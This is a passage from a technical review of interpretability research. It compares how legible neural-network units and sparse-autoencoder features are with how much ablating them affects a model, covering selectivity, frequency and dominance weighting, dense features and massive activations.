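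Amjad and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation within each group reverses in the pooled data. Suppose two first-layer neurons have mutual information with the class of 0.1 and 0.2, and ablating them causes damage of 5 and 6. Two second-layer neurons have mutual information of 0.7 and 0.8, and ablating them causes damage of 1 and 2. Damage rises with information within each layer but falls across all four neurons. In the real networks, deeper neurons revealed more about the class but were more redundant. Depth was therefore a confounder, because it affected both measurements.

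Depth doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues still found a negative relation in the early layers when they examined layers separately. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, may be one reason for the difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation between information and damage in networks that used it.

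Some layers were highly redundant. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, about 100 high-ranking neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. Two neurons can also reveal nothing about the class individually yet determine it together, for example if the class is "A" when exactly one of them fires and "B" otherwise. Both neurons are essential, but no score that relates a single neuron to the class would show this.

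### Units that many classes depend on

Units also differ in how many classes they affect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some only to specific classes and some to none. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence from image networks that units affecting more classes tend to be more legible.

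They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another scene classifier. To measure damage to a class, they tested how well the network could tell it from all the others, with chance at 50%. The four units most important for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the other 492 units instead left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. They ranked units on training images and measured the damage on separate ones, so the result doesn't come from picking units that happened to matter only on the images used to rank them.

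They then counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. Units that were important to more classes matched their concepts better, and units important to one class or none matched worse. The count does not measure how much damage each removal does, so this result relates legibility only to breadth of importance.

The scoring method could produce some of this link. It marks 1% of image positions for each unit, so even a perfect detector of a concept that covers only 0.1% of positions can't have an IoU above 10%. A concept that rarely appears in scene photographs probably also matters to few kinds of scene, so rarity could lower both the score and the count. The unit that detects aeroplanes had an IoU of only 9%, yet it separated aeroplanes from other objects in new images with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Comparing units whose concepts are equally common would show how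 much of the link remains.

The result also seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found that ablating units that matched concepts better reduced overall accuracy less. But their correlation covered all of AlexNet's units, so layer depth may have affected it, whereas the VGG-16 result comes from one layer.

In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues chose units by their labels and measured the effect of removing them from an image generator trained on pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images and left other objects unchanged. Walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. However, the labels came from the generated images, so they already described the network's output.

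### Accuracy while a neuron fires

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the labels of *Network Dissection* to logical combinations of concepts. One unit's original label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula amounting to "sports fields, except football fields" raised that to 0.17. The unit hadn't changed, so part of its low score came from the limited vocabulary.

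They then compared each neuron's IoU with the model's accuracy on the inputs where that neuron fired. In a scene classifier, the correlation was 0.31. In a model for natural language inference, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the correlation was −0.60. In the language model, the neurons that were easiest to describe followed crude rules. One fired when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't, and its firing favoured the answer "contradiction". Such rules often work on the training data but don't amount to understanding the sentences.

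Neither correlation measures the effect of removing a neuron. A neuron that fires on easy pictures would be associated with high accuracy even if nothing depended on it. A neuron that implements a bad rule could have a large effect on the model's answers by causing mistakes. The −0.60 correlation is therefore evidence that legible neurons can accompany poor performance, but not that they are unimportant.

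### Changing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation can't settle whether networks need selective units. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, and it misses properties that several units share. They instead changed how selective the units became, by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

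A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, α = −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Reducing selectivity to 0.12 returned accuracy to about its original level, and reducing it below 0.10 lowered accuracy increasingly. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% of its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet dropped to about 25%.

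A network could avoid the penalty by spreading class information across combinations of units. To check for this, the researchers searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so selectivity may have persisted there, spread across units.

These results show that networks can classify well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. The selective units in an ordinary network may still contribute to its performance, since a network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently. Networks may also still need interpretable units, because a unit can be interpretable and have low class selectivity, such as one that detects trees in many kinds of scene. The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020)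 uses work on single units as a cautionary example of researchers relying on appealing pictures without checking that the units' properties matter to the network.

The timing of the penalty mattered. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked a 50-layer network through 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training set. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty on those layers (α = −20) significantly reduced final accuracy if it began at the start of training, but had little effect if it began after one epoch or later. With a weak penalty (α = −1), the starting time made little difference. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't improve accuracy.

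Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly remnants from an early phase of training when they were useful. Their ablations partly support this. In those layers, removing selective neurons did more harm early in training than later, but removing random neurons did even more harm at every stage. In the last group of layers, selective neurons were more important than random ones throughout training. Whether an easily described response remains useful may therefore depend on where in the network it occurs.

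### How much depended on the definition of importance

Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet results show the effect of how damage is defined most clearly. With the same units, ablations and selectivity scores, switching from overall accuracy to the worst-hit class reversed the relation between selectivity and damage. Selectivity was still not a strong predictor of damage to the worst-hit class, with a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude. Other disagreements had different causes. Amjad and colleagues reversed a relation by ranking neurons within layers, and the positive result for VGG-16 used matches with concepts, not selectivity for classes.

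## Frequently firing and dominant SAE features

Most of an SAE's activation comes from a small part of its dictionary. Across more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the median SAE needed only 3.3% of its features to account for half of all activation. A single feature could supply up to 60% of the activation on an average input. A researcher who scores a random sample of features will mostly pick ones that contribute very little, and the average score will barely depend on the few that contribute most. The researcher could therefore miss that the heavily used features are unusually easy or hard to describe.

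### Weighting scores by firing frequency

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the plain average can mislead for this reason. If someone runs a model on an ordinary prompt and looks up the labels of the active features, the quality of what they read depends mainly on the features that fire often. The team recommended reporting a second average, in which each feature's score sᵢ counts in proportion to its firing frequency pᵢ:

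weighted score = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

This is the average score per firing, where the usual figure is the average score per feature.

Their example is a deliberately bad SAE in which most features each detect one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a few others reconstruct the activations on their own. To use invented numbers, suppose 9,900 pair detectors each fire on 0.01% of tokens and score 0.9, and 100 other features each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.12, because about 98% of firings come from the 100 low-scoring features.

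Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Many SAEs limit the average number of features active per token, which equals the sum of all the features' firing frequencies. One feature that fires on half of all tokens therefore uses as much of this limit as 500 features that each fire on 0.1%. Smith and colleagues added a penalty on the square of each feature's frequency, which mainly discourages features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. They applied it to JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature fires only above a learned threshold, and compared the results with standard SAEs of several types. Each SAE had 131,000 features and took its input from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To score a label, the team had a language model use it to estimate the feature's peak activation in each passage, then calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

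The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. With frequency weighting, nearly all the SAEs scored lower when more features were active per token, although the JumpReLU variants' scores rose again when the most features were active. At every level of sparsity, features that fired more often scored lower. The new penalty removed most of the frequently firing features and tended to raise the weighted score, but it made reconstruction slightly worse.

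The team was unsure whether this made the SAEs better. The frequent features might represent something meaningful that researchers do not yet understand. The penalty might also split one frequent feature into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret.

Zhang and Wang describe two features that show what such a split could look like, although they come from an ordinary TopK SAE for the small model Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. The researchers added each direction, at equal strength, to prompts where neither feature was active. The logit of "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 with one and 0.61 with the other. Both features have simple labels, but a reader couldn't tell from the labels that the two have similar effects. If a penalty produced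 many such pairs, explanation scores could rise without improving our understanding of what the model does with the features.

### Ranking features by dominance

Frequency weighting ignores activation strength, so a feature that fires faintly on every token gets the largest possible weight. Zhang and Wang instead rank features by dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on an input:

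ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

If three features fire on a token with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is its average dominance over inputs. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens and supplies a fifth of the activation each time has a mean dominance of 0.02. Mean dominance therefore rises with both frequency and relative strength.

Their test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), divides an SAE's features into four equal groups by mean dominance and draws 20 features from each. For each feature, a language model reads the 20 sequences with the strongest activations, without seeing the activation values, and writes a short explanation. A second language model acts as judge. It reads the explanation and three new examples, one each with low, medium and high activation, and ranks the examples by activation strength. The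 score is the share of 20 such questions on which the judge gets the whole order right. Random guessing would score about 16.7%, because three examples can be ordered in six ways.

Ranking can catch errors about activation strength that yes-or-no scoring can miss. In a test on 80 artificial features, each feature had one correct explanation and one that swapped the triggers for strong and medium activation. Both explanations correctly identified when the feature was active. DAME scored the correct one higher for all 80 features, while tests based on detection or marked tokens did so for at most 22.

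The test also excludes rare features by requiring each feature to fire in at least 80 sequences. The usual sample contains 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, so a feature must fire in at least 5% of sequences, or on about 0.3% of tokens if firings are independent across tokens. Even the least dominant group therefore consists of fairly common features, and the results provide little evidence about the rare ones that make up much of a large dictionary.

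### The size of the gap

Across all the SAEs in the main benchmark, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. The dominant features did worse in 65.2% of SAEs. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸), but it is small. On a 20-question test, 2.3 percentage points is less than half a question, and both groups scored far above chance.

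The gap varied with the type of SAE. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. The table shows the gap for each type alongside the number of features that typically fire at once.

| SAE type | Dominant quarter minus the rest (points) | Statistically significant | Median active features, as % of the layer's dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −5.9 | yes | 5 |
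| TopK | −5.1 | yes | 7 |
| Matryoshka | −4.0 | yes | 5 |
| P-annealing | −3.2 | yes | 21 |
| Standard ReLU | −1.1 | yes | 33 |
| JumpReLU | +1.1 | no | 53 |
| Gated | +1.7 | no | 127 |

The gap is largest where few features fire at once and disappears where many do. Zhang and Wang attribute the two exceptions to training settings that left the JumpReLU and Gated SAEs too dense. The typical Gated SAE had 1,383 active features per token, so even a dominant feature supplied only a small share. They also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data built from 128 known concepts, where they could control sparsity and measure how cleanly a feature matched one concept. On this data, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed a significant deficit for dominant features, but only 3 of the 15 Gated SAEs did. Density may therefore explain the JumpReLU exception, but the artificial data give little support for it as an explanation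 of the Gated exception.

Results also depended on the model. The gap was −6.3 points in one large set of SAEs for Pythia-160M and +2.7 points in the researchers' own SAEs for GPT-2 small. Among larger models, dominant features did worse in 75% of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of SAEs for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. If dominance made no difference, we would expect them to do worse in half of the SAEs. The main benchmark covered models only up to 2.7 billion parameters, so the evidence that dominant features are harder to describe comes mostly from small models.

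Firing frequency does not account for the gap. Zhang and Wang paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one from the same SAE whose frequency rank was within ten percentile points. They found partners for about 70% of the dominant features. The gap was −1.6 points before matching and −2.1 points in the matched pairs (95% interval −3.1 to −1.1). Stricter and looser matching gave similar results.

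This is relevant to claim (b), that activation statistics drive both scores and importance, but it tests only one of those statistics. When two features fire equally often, the more dominant one must supply a larger share of the activation when it fires, so relative strength could still explain the gap. The kind of content dominant features respond to could also explain it.

### What the ranking test picks up

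The choice of language models changed the size of the gap more than matching did. Zhang and Wang tested six SAEs, using Mistral 7B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as both explainers and judges. The dominant features scored lower on average in all four explainer-judge pairings, but the gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points. In a separate set of 28 SAEs, raising the suggested length of explanations from 15 to 60 words hardly changed the gap, so short explanations are probably not the cause.

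The gap also depended on the scoring method. Zhang and Wang used a yes-or-no test to rescore the same features in two SAEs that had shown gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points under DAME. The gaps vanished, with the dominant features ahead by 0.1 and 0.4 points. Zhang and Wang interpret this as a blind spot in the yes-or-no test. The result also suggests a narrower reading of their main finding, that the labels may predict where dominant features fire as well as they do for other features, and do worse only at predicting how strongly they fire. The comparison covered only two SAEs, chosen for their large gaps, so it can't show which reading holds more widely.

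Part of the difficulty may come from the examples shown to the explainer. Among dominant features, low-scoring explanations mentioned XML tags and attributes far more often than other explanations did. One label that named tags and attributes like "minOccurs" scored 0%, while a label for commas that separate items in a list scored 100%. The explainer receives only the 20 sequences that activate a feature most strongly, so a feature that peaks on XML but also fires across ordinary prose could get a label that covers a small part of its activity. Zhang and Wang did not test this possibility.

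Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as "those contributing most to model computation", but dominance measures a feature's share of activation, not the effect of ablating it. It also leaves out the length of the decoder direction, so in SAEs where that length can vary, two features may add equally large vectors and still differ in dominance. Still, activation size correlates strongly with output change in Pythia-410M, so dominant features plausibly tend to have larger effects.

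### A difference hidden by frequency matching

Matching on frequency can also conceal a real difference, as happened in a study of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) asked whether "stable" features are easier to interpret. A feature is stable if SAEs trained from different random starting points learn nearly the same decoder direction. Stability is not importance, but the same design could be used to compare important features with unimportant ones.

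Their first comparison matched the most and least stable features on activation frequency and found no difference in interpretability. But after matching, both groups consisted of frequently firing features, almost none of which were clearly interpretable, so the comparison couldn't show which group was more interpretable.

Jedryszek and Crook then studied 141 features from a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. Their test used no explanations. A language model was given five stretches of protein, four of which activated the feature, and had to pick out the one that didn't. A feature passed if the model was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Nine of the 17 stable features passed, compared with only 8 of the other 124.

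A separate analysis of 12,204 features from 21 layers used biological annotations instead of a language model to judge interpretability. It compared the share of interpretable features among stable features with the share among all features in the same frequency band, ranking frequency within each layer. Interpretable features were 1.72 times as common among stable features between the 20th and 60th percentiles, and about 1.45 times as common between the 60th and 80th. There was no difference in the top fifth. An overall figure would not have shown this variation, and a sample from only the top fifth would have suggested that stability was unrelated to interpretability.

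The 9-in-17 result is partly exploratory because the researchers chose the lower band after the null result, knowing that the annotation-based effect was concentrated there. The intruder test also captures a limited kind of legibility, since passing it meant little more than firing consistently on the same amino acid. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids picked the intruder in 36.3% of trials, slightly more often than the language model, which did so in 34.3%.

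Zhang and Wang's matched comparison did not have this problem, because its scores averaged about 60%, leaving room for differences in both directions. When a frequency-matched study finds no relation between legibility and importance, though, it is worth checking whether scores varied at all within the matched groups.

### What always-on features do

Low scores for frequent features could mean that the features are meaningless byproducts of training, or that they do something text examples don't show. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and they mostly studied SAEs Google released for Gemma 2 2B.

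One experiment tested whether training creates dense features regardless of the data. It removed the directions of all the dense features at layer 25 from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When the experiment instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE learned dense features again. Dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations, though the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it.

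Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. A label for one feature in a pair describes only half of that quantity's range.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features by function, and several of the groups are hard to label from short excerpts. Some features track position, such as distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Inserting extra line breaks did not disrupt the paragraph features, so they seem to follow real paragraph changes. An explainer given a few dozen tokens from the middle of a document usually can't tell where the paragraph began, and DAME's sequences were only 16 tokens long. Such a feature would seem to fire on arbitrary words, even though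 "rises through the paragraph" describes it well.

Other features appear to mark whichever topic is current. In one text, a feature fired on facts about a casino while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model's activations towards one feature or the other and asked a language model which feature's examples the output resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the answer was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

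If that interpretation is right, the standard labelling procedure must fail on these features, because it labels a feature by what examples from many documents have in common, while the meaning of these features is consistent only within a document. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the features represent some general property that people find hard to name.

Near the end of the model, some dense features are easier to understand from the tokens they affect than from the tokens they fire on. One feature at layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "R". The words it fires on need not contain that letter, because the model is predicting the next token.

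The most direct evidence that dense features have a function comes from those that lie largely in a part of the activation space with very little direct influence on the next token. These made up 40% of the dense features at layer 25. They were hard to interpret from the tokens on which they fired, and the tokens they promoted were mostly strings that rarely appeared in the training data. When the researchers removed the direction shared by one pair of these features, the entropy of the model's predictions fell, meaning the predictions became more confident.

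The effect depends on the same final rescaling that contributes to self-repair. A large value along a direction that hardly affects the logits still makes the activations larger overall, so rescaling shrinks everything else. This brings the logits closer together and spreads probability over more tokens. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, removing the direction changed entropy much less.

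Other features of this kind had a negligible effect on entropy, and their role is unknown. Even for the pair that did affect it, the apparent importance depends on the metric. Shrinking all the logits together changes the model's confidence but not the order of the logits, so removing the pair would change cross-entropy or KL divergence but might not change how often the model's top choice is correct.

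## Very large activations and importance rankings

In most large language models, a few activation values are thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) roughly define a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, they found at most four among about 40,000 values. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

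The researchers then changed these values at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75% and destroyed its ability to predict text. Accuracy was 68.94% when they set the values to their averages instead. The values must be large for the model to work, but they hardly change with the text, so they act much like a bias, a constant that a layer adds to every input.

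An SAE feature that helps reconstruct a very large, constant activation can have a huge ablation effect without representing anything about the text.

### How one direction comes to dominate a layer

Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can read, even when it has no useful information to move. In that case, many heads direct their attention to the tokens with massive activations.

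Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early steps add massive activations to this total, where they stay through the middle layers until a few late steps add opposite values that cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they appear abruptly in a single layer, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they appear once one input channel passes a threshold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could also suppress either massive activations or attention sinks by changing the model's design, without making it worse at predicting text. The damage from zeroing massive activations therefore shows that a trained model has come to depend on them, but not that language models need them.

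The first principal component (PC1) of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most. Variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme tokens can determine this direction. Suppose 1% of tokens lie 3,000 units out along one direction and the rest lie near zero. Suppose also that all other directions together have a variance of 3,600. The variance along the first direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² = 89,100, or 96% of the total.

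Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of each text reduced PC1's share from 96.7% to 3.9%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which also has massive activations at later tokens, the share stayed at 99.7%. In untrained copies of Pythia-160M, PC1 held only about 4% to 5% of the variance at each layer.

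### Why the most important features differ between runs

Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on the same activations from each model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

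The most important features recurred less often than average in seven of the ten models. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 held the least variance, 87% and 92% of the 50 most important features recurred. This lower recurrence is confined to the top of the ranking. Across all features, importance and recurrence had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.19 in every model.

For example, suppose an activation is 100 units long and points exactly along PC1. An SAE can reconstruct it perfectly with one feature that points the same way and has an activation of 100. It can also use two features that point 60° away from PC1 on opposite sides, each with an activation of 100. Each contributes 50 units along PC1 and 86.6 units perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel, so the reconstruction is again perfect. This works for any direction perpendicular to PC1, so there are infinitely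 many perfect solutions. A TopK SAE limits how many features fire but not how strongly, so all these solutions have the same training loss.

Removing only one feature of the pair leaves the reconstruction with 50 units along PC1 and adds 86.6 units perpendicular to PC1 that were not in the original activation. The squared error is 50² + 86.6² = 10,000, the same as from removing both features, and three quarters of it comes from the perpendicular part. In Li and Janson's terms, much of the damage would be spoofing, because the ablation inserts false information.

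Real SAEs show the same pattern. About 1% of the features in each SAE were partly aligned with PC1, and almost none of these features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, recurred. Tiles accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportionate share of the total ablation damage, with the lowest figures in the Gemma models. To find the source of the damage, Delisle and Tan split each top-50 feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. In GPT-2, removing only the outside part did 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole feature, while removing only the PC1 part did about 1% as much. Removing only the outside part did 92% as much damage in Qwen-2.5-7B and 71% as much in Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest figure among the nine models tested.

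Removing all 50 features at once gave a different result, raising the loss in Qwen-2.5-7B by 5.65. Removing only their PC1 parts raised it by 4.43, and removing only their outside parts raised it by 1.98. This fits cancellation, because jointly removing parts that cancel each other does little harm.

The two-feature example exaggerates the freedom a real SAE has. In 40 attempts to retrain only the features most aligned with PC1 from new starting points, none came within 1% of the original reconstruction error in the same number of training steps. The alternative solutions may be slightly worse in practice, or just hard for training to reach.

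A penalty on total activation should favour the single aligned feature, because it needs a total activation of 100 while the pair needs 200. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. Standard ReLU SAEs already have this penalty, and 95% to 100% of their top 50 features recurred in every model tested. The instability therefore mainly affects newer designs such as TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. However, recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful, since 73% of GPT-2's top 50 features were still partly aligned with PC1 under the strongest penalty.

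The ranking also depended on where and how the researchers measured damage. When they excluded each text's first token from the loss, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%, although the SAEs were the same. When they replaced a feature's nonzero activations with nonzero values it takes elsewhere, rather than with zero, the share was 83% in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

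### Removing the dominant direction

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance it explains. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share is

U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂,

where U₁ is the unexplained share along PC1 and U₂ is the unexplained share everywhere else. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to zero and U is about (1 − w) × U₂. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, yet the formula gives a total of only 0.04%, so they appeared to explain 99.96%.

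Many public SAEs avoid most of this problem because their developers normalised the activations or left out extreme tokens. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the typical error outside PC1 was 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported error, but for Gemma Scope 2 it was 2.1 times.

Delisle and Tan propose a correction called a bypass. They subtract the PC1 part from each activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the PC1 part back before the activation returns to the language model. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. One reason is that, at tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features for PC1-aligned directions.

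A simpler correction keeps the existing SAE and drops features aligned with PC1 from the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. Removing the new top features did much less damage. In GPT-2, removing one raised loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

### Explanation scores for the most important features

Delisle and Tan also compared legibility with importance directly. In one SAE for each of eight models, they took the 100 features whose ablation did the most damage and 100 random active features. They used a form of detection scoring in which the explainer wrote one sentence from up to 30 passages covering the feature's whole range of activation, and the judge read up to 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 where it didn't.

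The score is the AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a random passage where the feature fires above a random passage where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B as explainer and judge, then swapped their roles. In a harder test, which better exposes labels that are too broad, the inactive passages activated a different feature with a similar decoder direction. Each cell below gives the average score for the important features, then for the random ones.

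| Model studied | Qwen explains, Mistral judges | Mistral explains, Qwen judges | Harder test, Qwen explains | Harder test, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 / 0.753 | 0.665 / 0.714 | 0.411 / 0.677 | 0.629 / 0.672 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 / 0.789 | 0.586 / 0.764 | 0.509 / 0.670 | 0.625 / 0.673 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 / 0.832 | 0.789 / 0.786 | 0.679 / 0.708 | 0.684 / 0.705 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 / 0.819 | 0.831 / 0.783 | 0.780 / 0.675 | 0.779 / 0.691 |

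These results mostly contradict claim (a), that explanation scores rise with importance. Across all eight models and both pairings of explainer and judge, the important features scored lower than the random ones in 13 of 16 comparisons on the ordinary test and in 14 of 16 on the harder one. With Qwen as the explainer, the labels for GPT-2's most important features did slightly worse than guessing. The size of the gap between important and random features depended heavily on which language models were used as explainer and judge, as it did in Zhang and Wang's work on dominant features. Swapping the two reduced GPT-2's gap from 0.283 to 0.049.

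The bypass removed most of the gap on the ordinary test. In GPT-2, with Qwen writing the explanations, the average score of the important features rose from 0.470 to 0.727, compared with 0.757 for random features. In Qwen-2.5-7B it rose from 0.521 to 0.722, compared with 0.818. Averaged over all 16 comparisons, the gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.03. Much of the original gap therefore came from features that rebuild PC1.

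In Llama-3.1-8B, the bypass had the opposite effect, lowering the important features' average from 0.835 to 0.742 with Qwen explaining and from 0.831 to 0.733 with Mistral explaining. Both lowered averages were below those of random features. This is probably because Llama's tiles fire almost only on the marker that begins every text, a pattern that a label can describe easily even though the features are as unstable as tiles in other models. The same large activations thus seem to have made important features look hard to describe in GPT-2 and easy to describe in Llama.

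Even with the bypass, important features usually scored lower than random ones. On the ordinary test they scored lower in 13 of the 16 comparisons, higher in two and tied in one. On the harder test they scored lower in all 16, by an average of 0.06. This may be because their labels are less specific, or because they have closer neighbours in the SAE, which would make the harder test more difficult for them.

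The remaining gaps are small, and the evidence for them is limited. Delisle and Tan's 95% intervals are for the change produced by the bypass, not the difference between important and random features. The 16 comparisons are not independent, because each feature appears in both pairings. The experiment used one SAE and one middle layer per model, which is a serious limit for standard SAEs because a second run would produce mostly different top features. The two groups weren't matched on how often or how strongly their features fire. The results count against (a). The bypass supports (b) by showing that very large activations account for much of the gap, but other activation statistics could explain the rest.

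### Editing subject–verb agreement

If the corrected ranking finds features that do more than rebuild a constant, those features should be more useful for controlling a specific behaviour. Delisle and Tan tested this with prompts where the model must choose between "is" and "are". After "The keys near the cabinet", for example, it should prefer "are". They chose five features from the top 50 and copied in their activations from a prompt with a singular subject. An edit succeeded if the model switched to "is" and did not switch when the copied activations came from a prompt where only the other noun ("cabinet" in this example) had changed.

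No edit using the original ranking's top 50 features succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, and none using random features did either. Excluding PC1-aligned features from the ranking raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the original ranking was already stable, the rate was about 65% with or without this correction. Doubling the edit strength in GPT-2 raised the corrected ranking's success rate to 49.4%, while the original ranking's rate stayed at zero.

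In Pythia-1.4B, a single feature accounted for almost all of the effect, with a success rate of 31.8% compared with 31.9% for five features. So the corrected top 50 contained at least one feature relevant to agreement, but that doesn't mean the other 49 had clear roles. The correction didn't help everywhere. No set of features succeeded in Pythia-160M, and in a similar test on Mary-and-John sentences, the corrected rate was 12.3% in GPT-2 and below 4% in every other model.

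### Activation size and role in smaller networks

Activation size can be a poor guide to importance even without massive activations. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, studied a small network that predicts the properties of 350 animals. A layer of 24 units represents which of 36 kinds of property the network should predict. For each kind, they tested all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations of units kept and units set to zero.

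They then gave each combination a weight proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the network's accuracy with that combination. If q is the share of the total weight on combinations that keep a given unit, the unit's importance is

1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A unit that makes no difference has q = 0.5 and an importance of 0. If 95% of the weight is on combinations that keep the unit, its importance is about 0.71. A harmful unit can also score highly, because successful combinations tend to leave it out. The method tries each unit with every combination of the others, so it can detect a unit that matters only when a backup is missing.

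The correlation between importance and activation was 0.661, so activation accounted for about 44% of the variation in importance. Many strongly active units were unimportant. Zero-ablation makes some correlation inevitable. Nam and colleagues tested only this kind of network, trained on one dataset, and did not label its units, so the result covers activation size and importance but not legibility.

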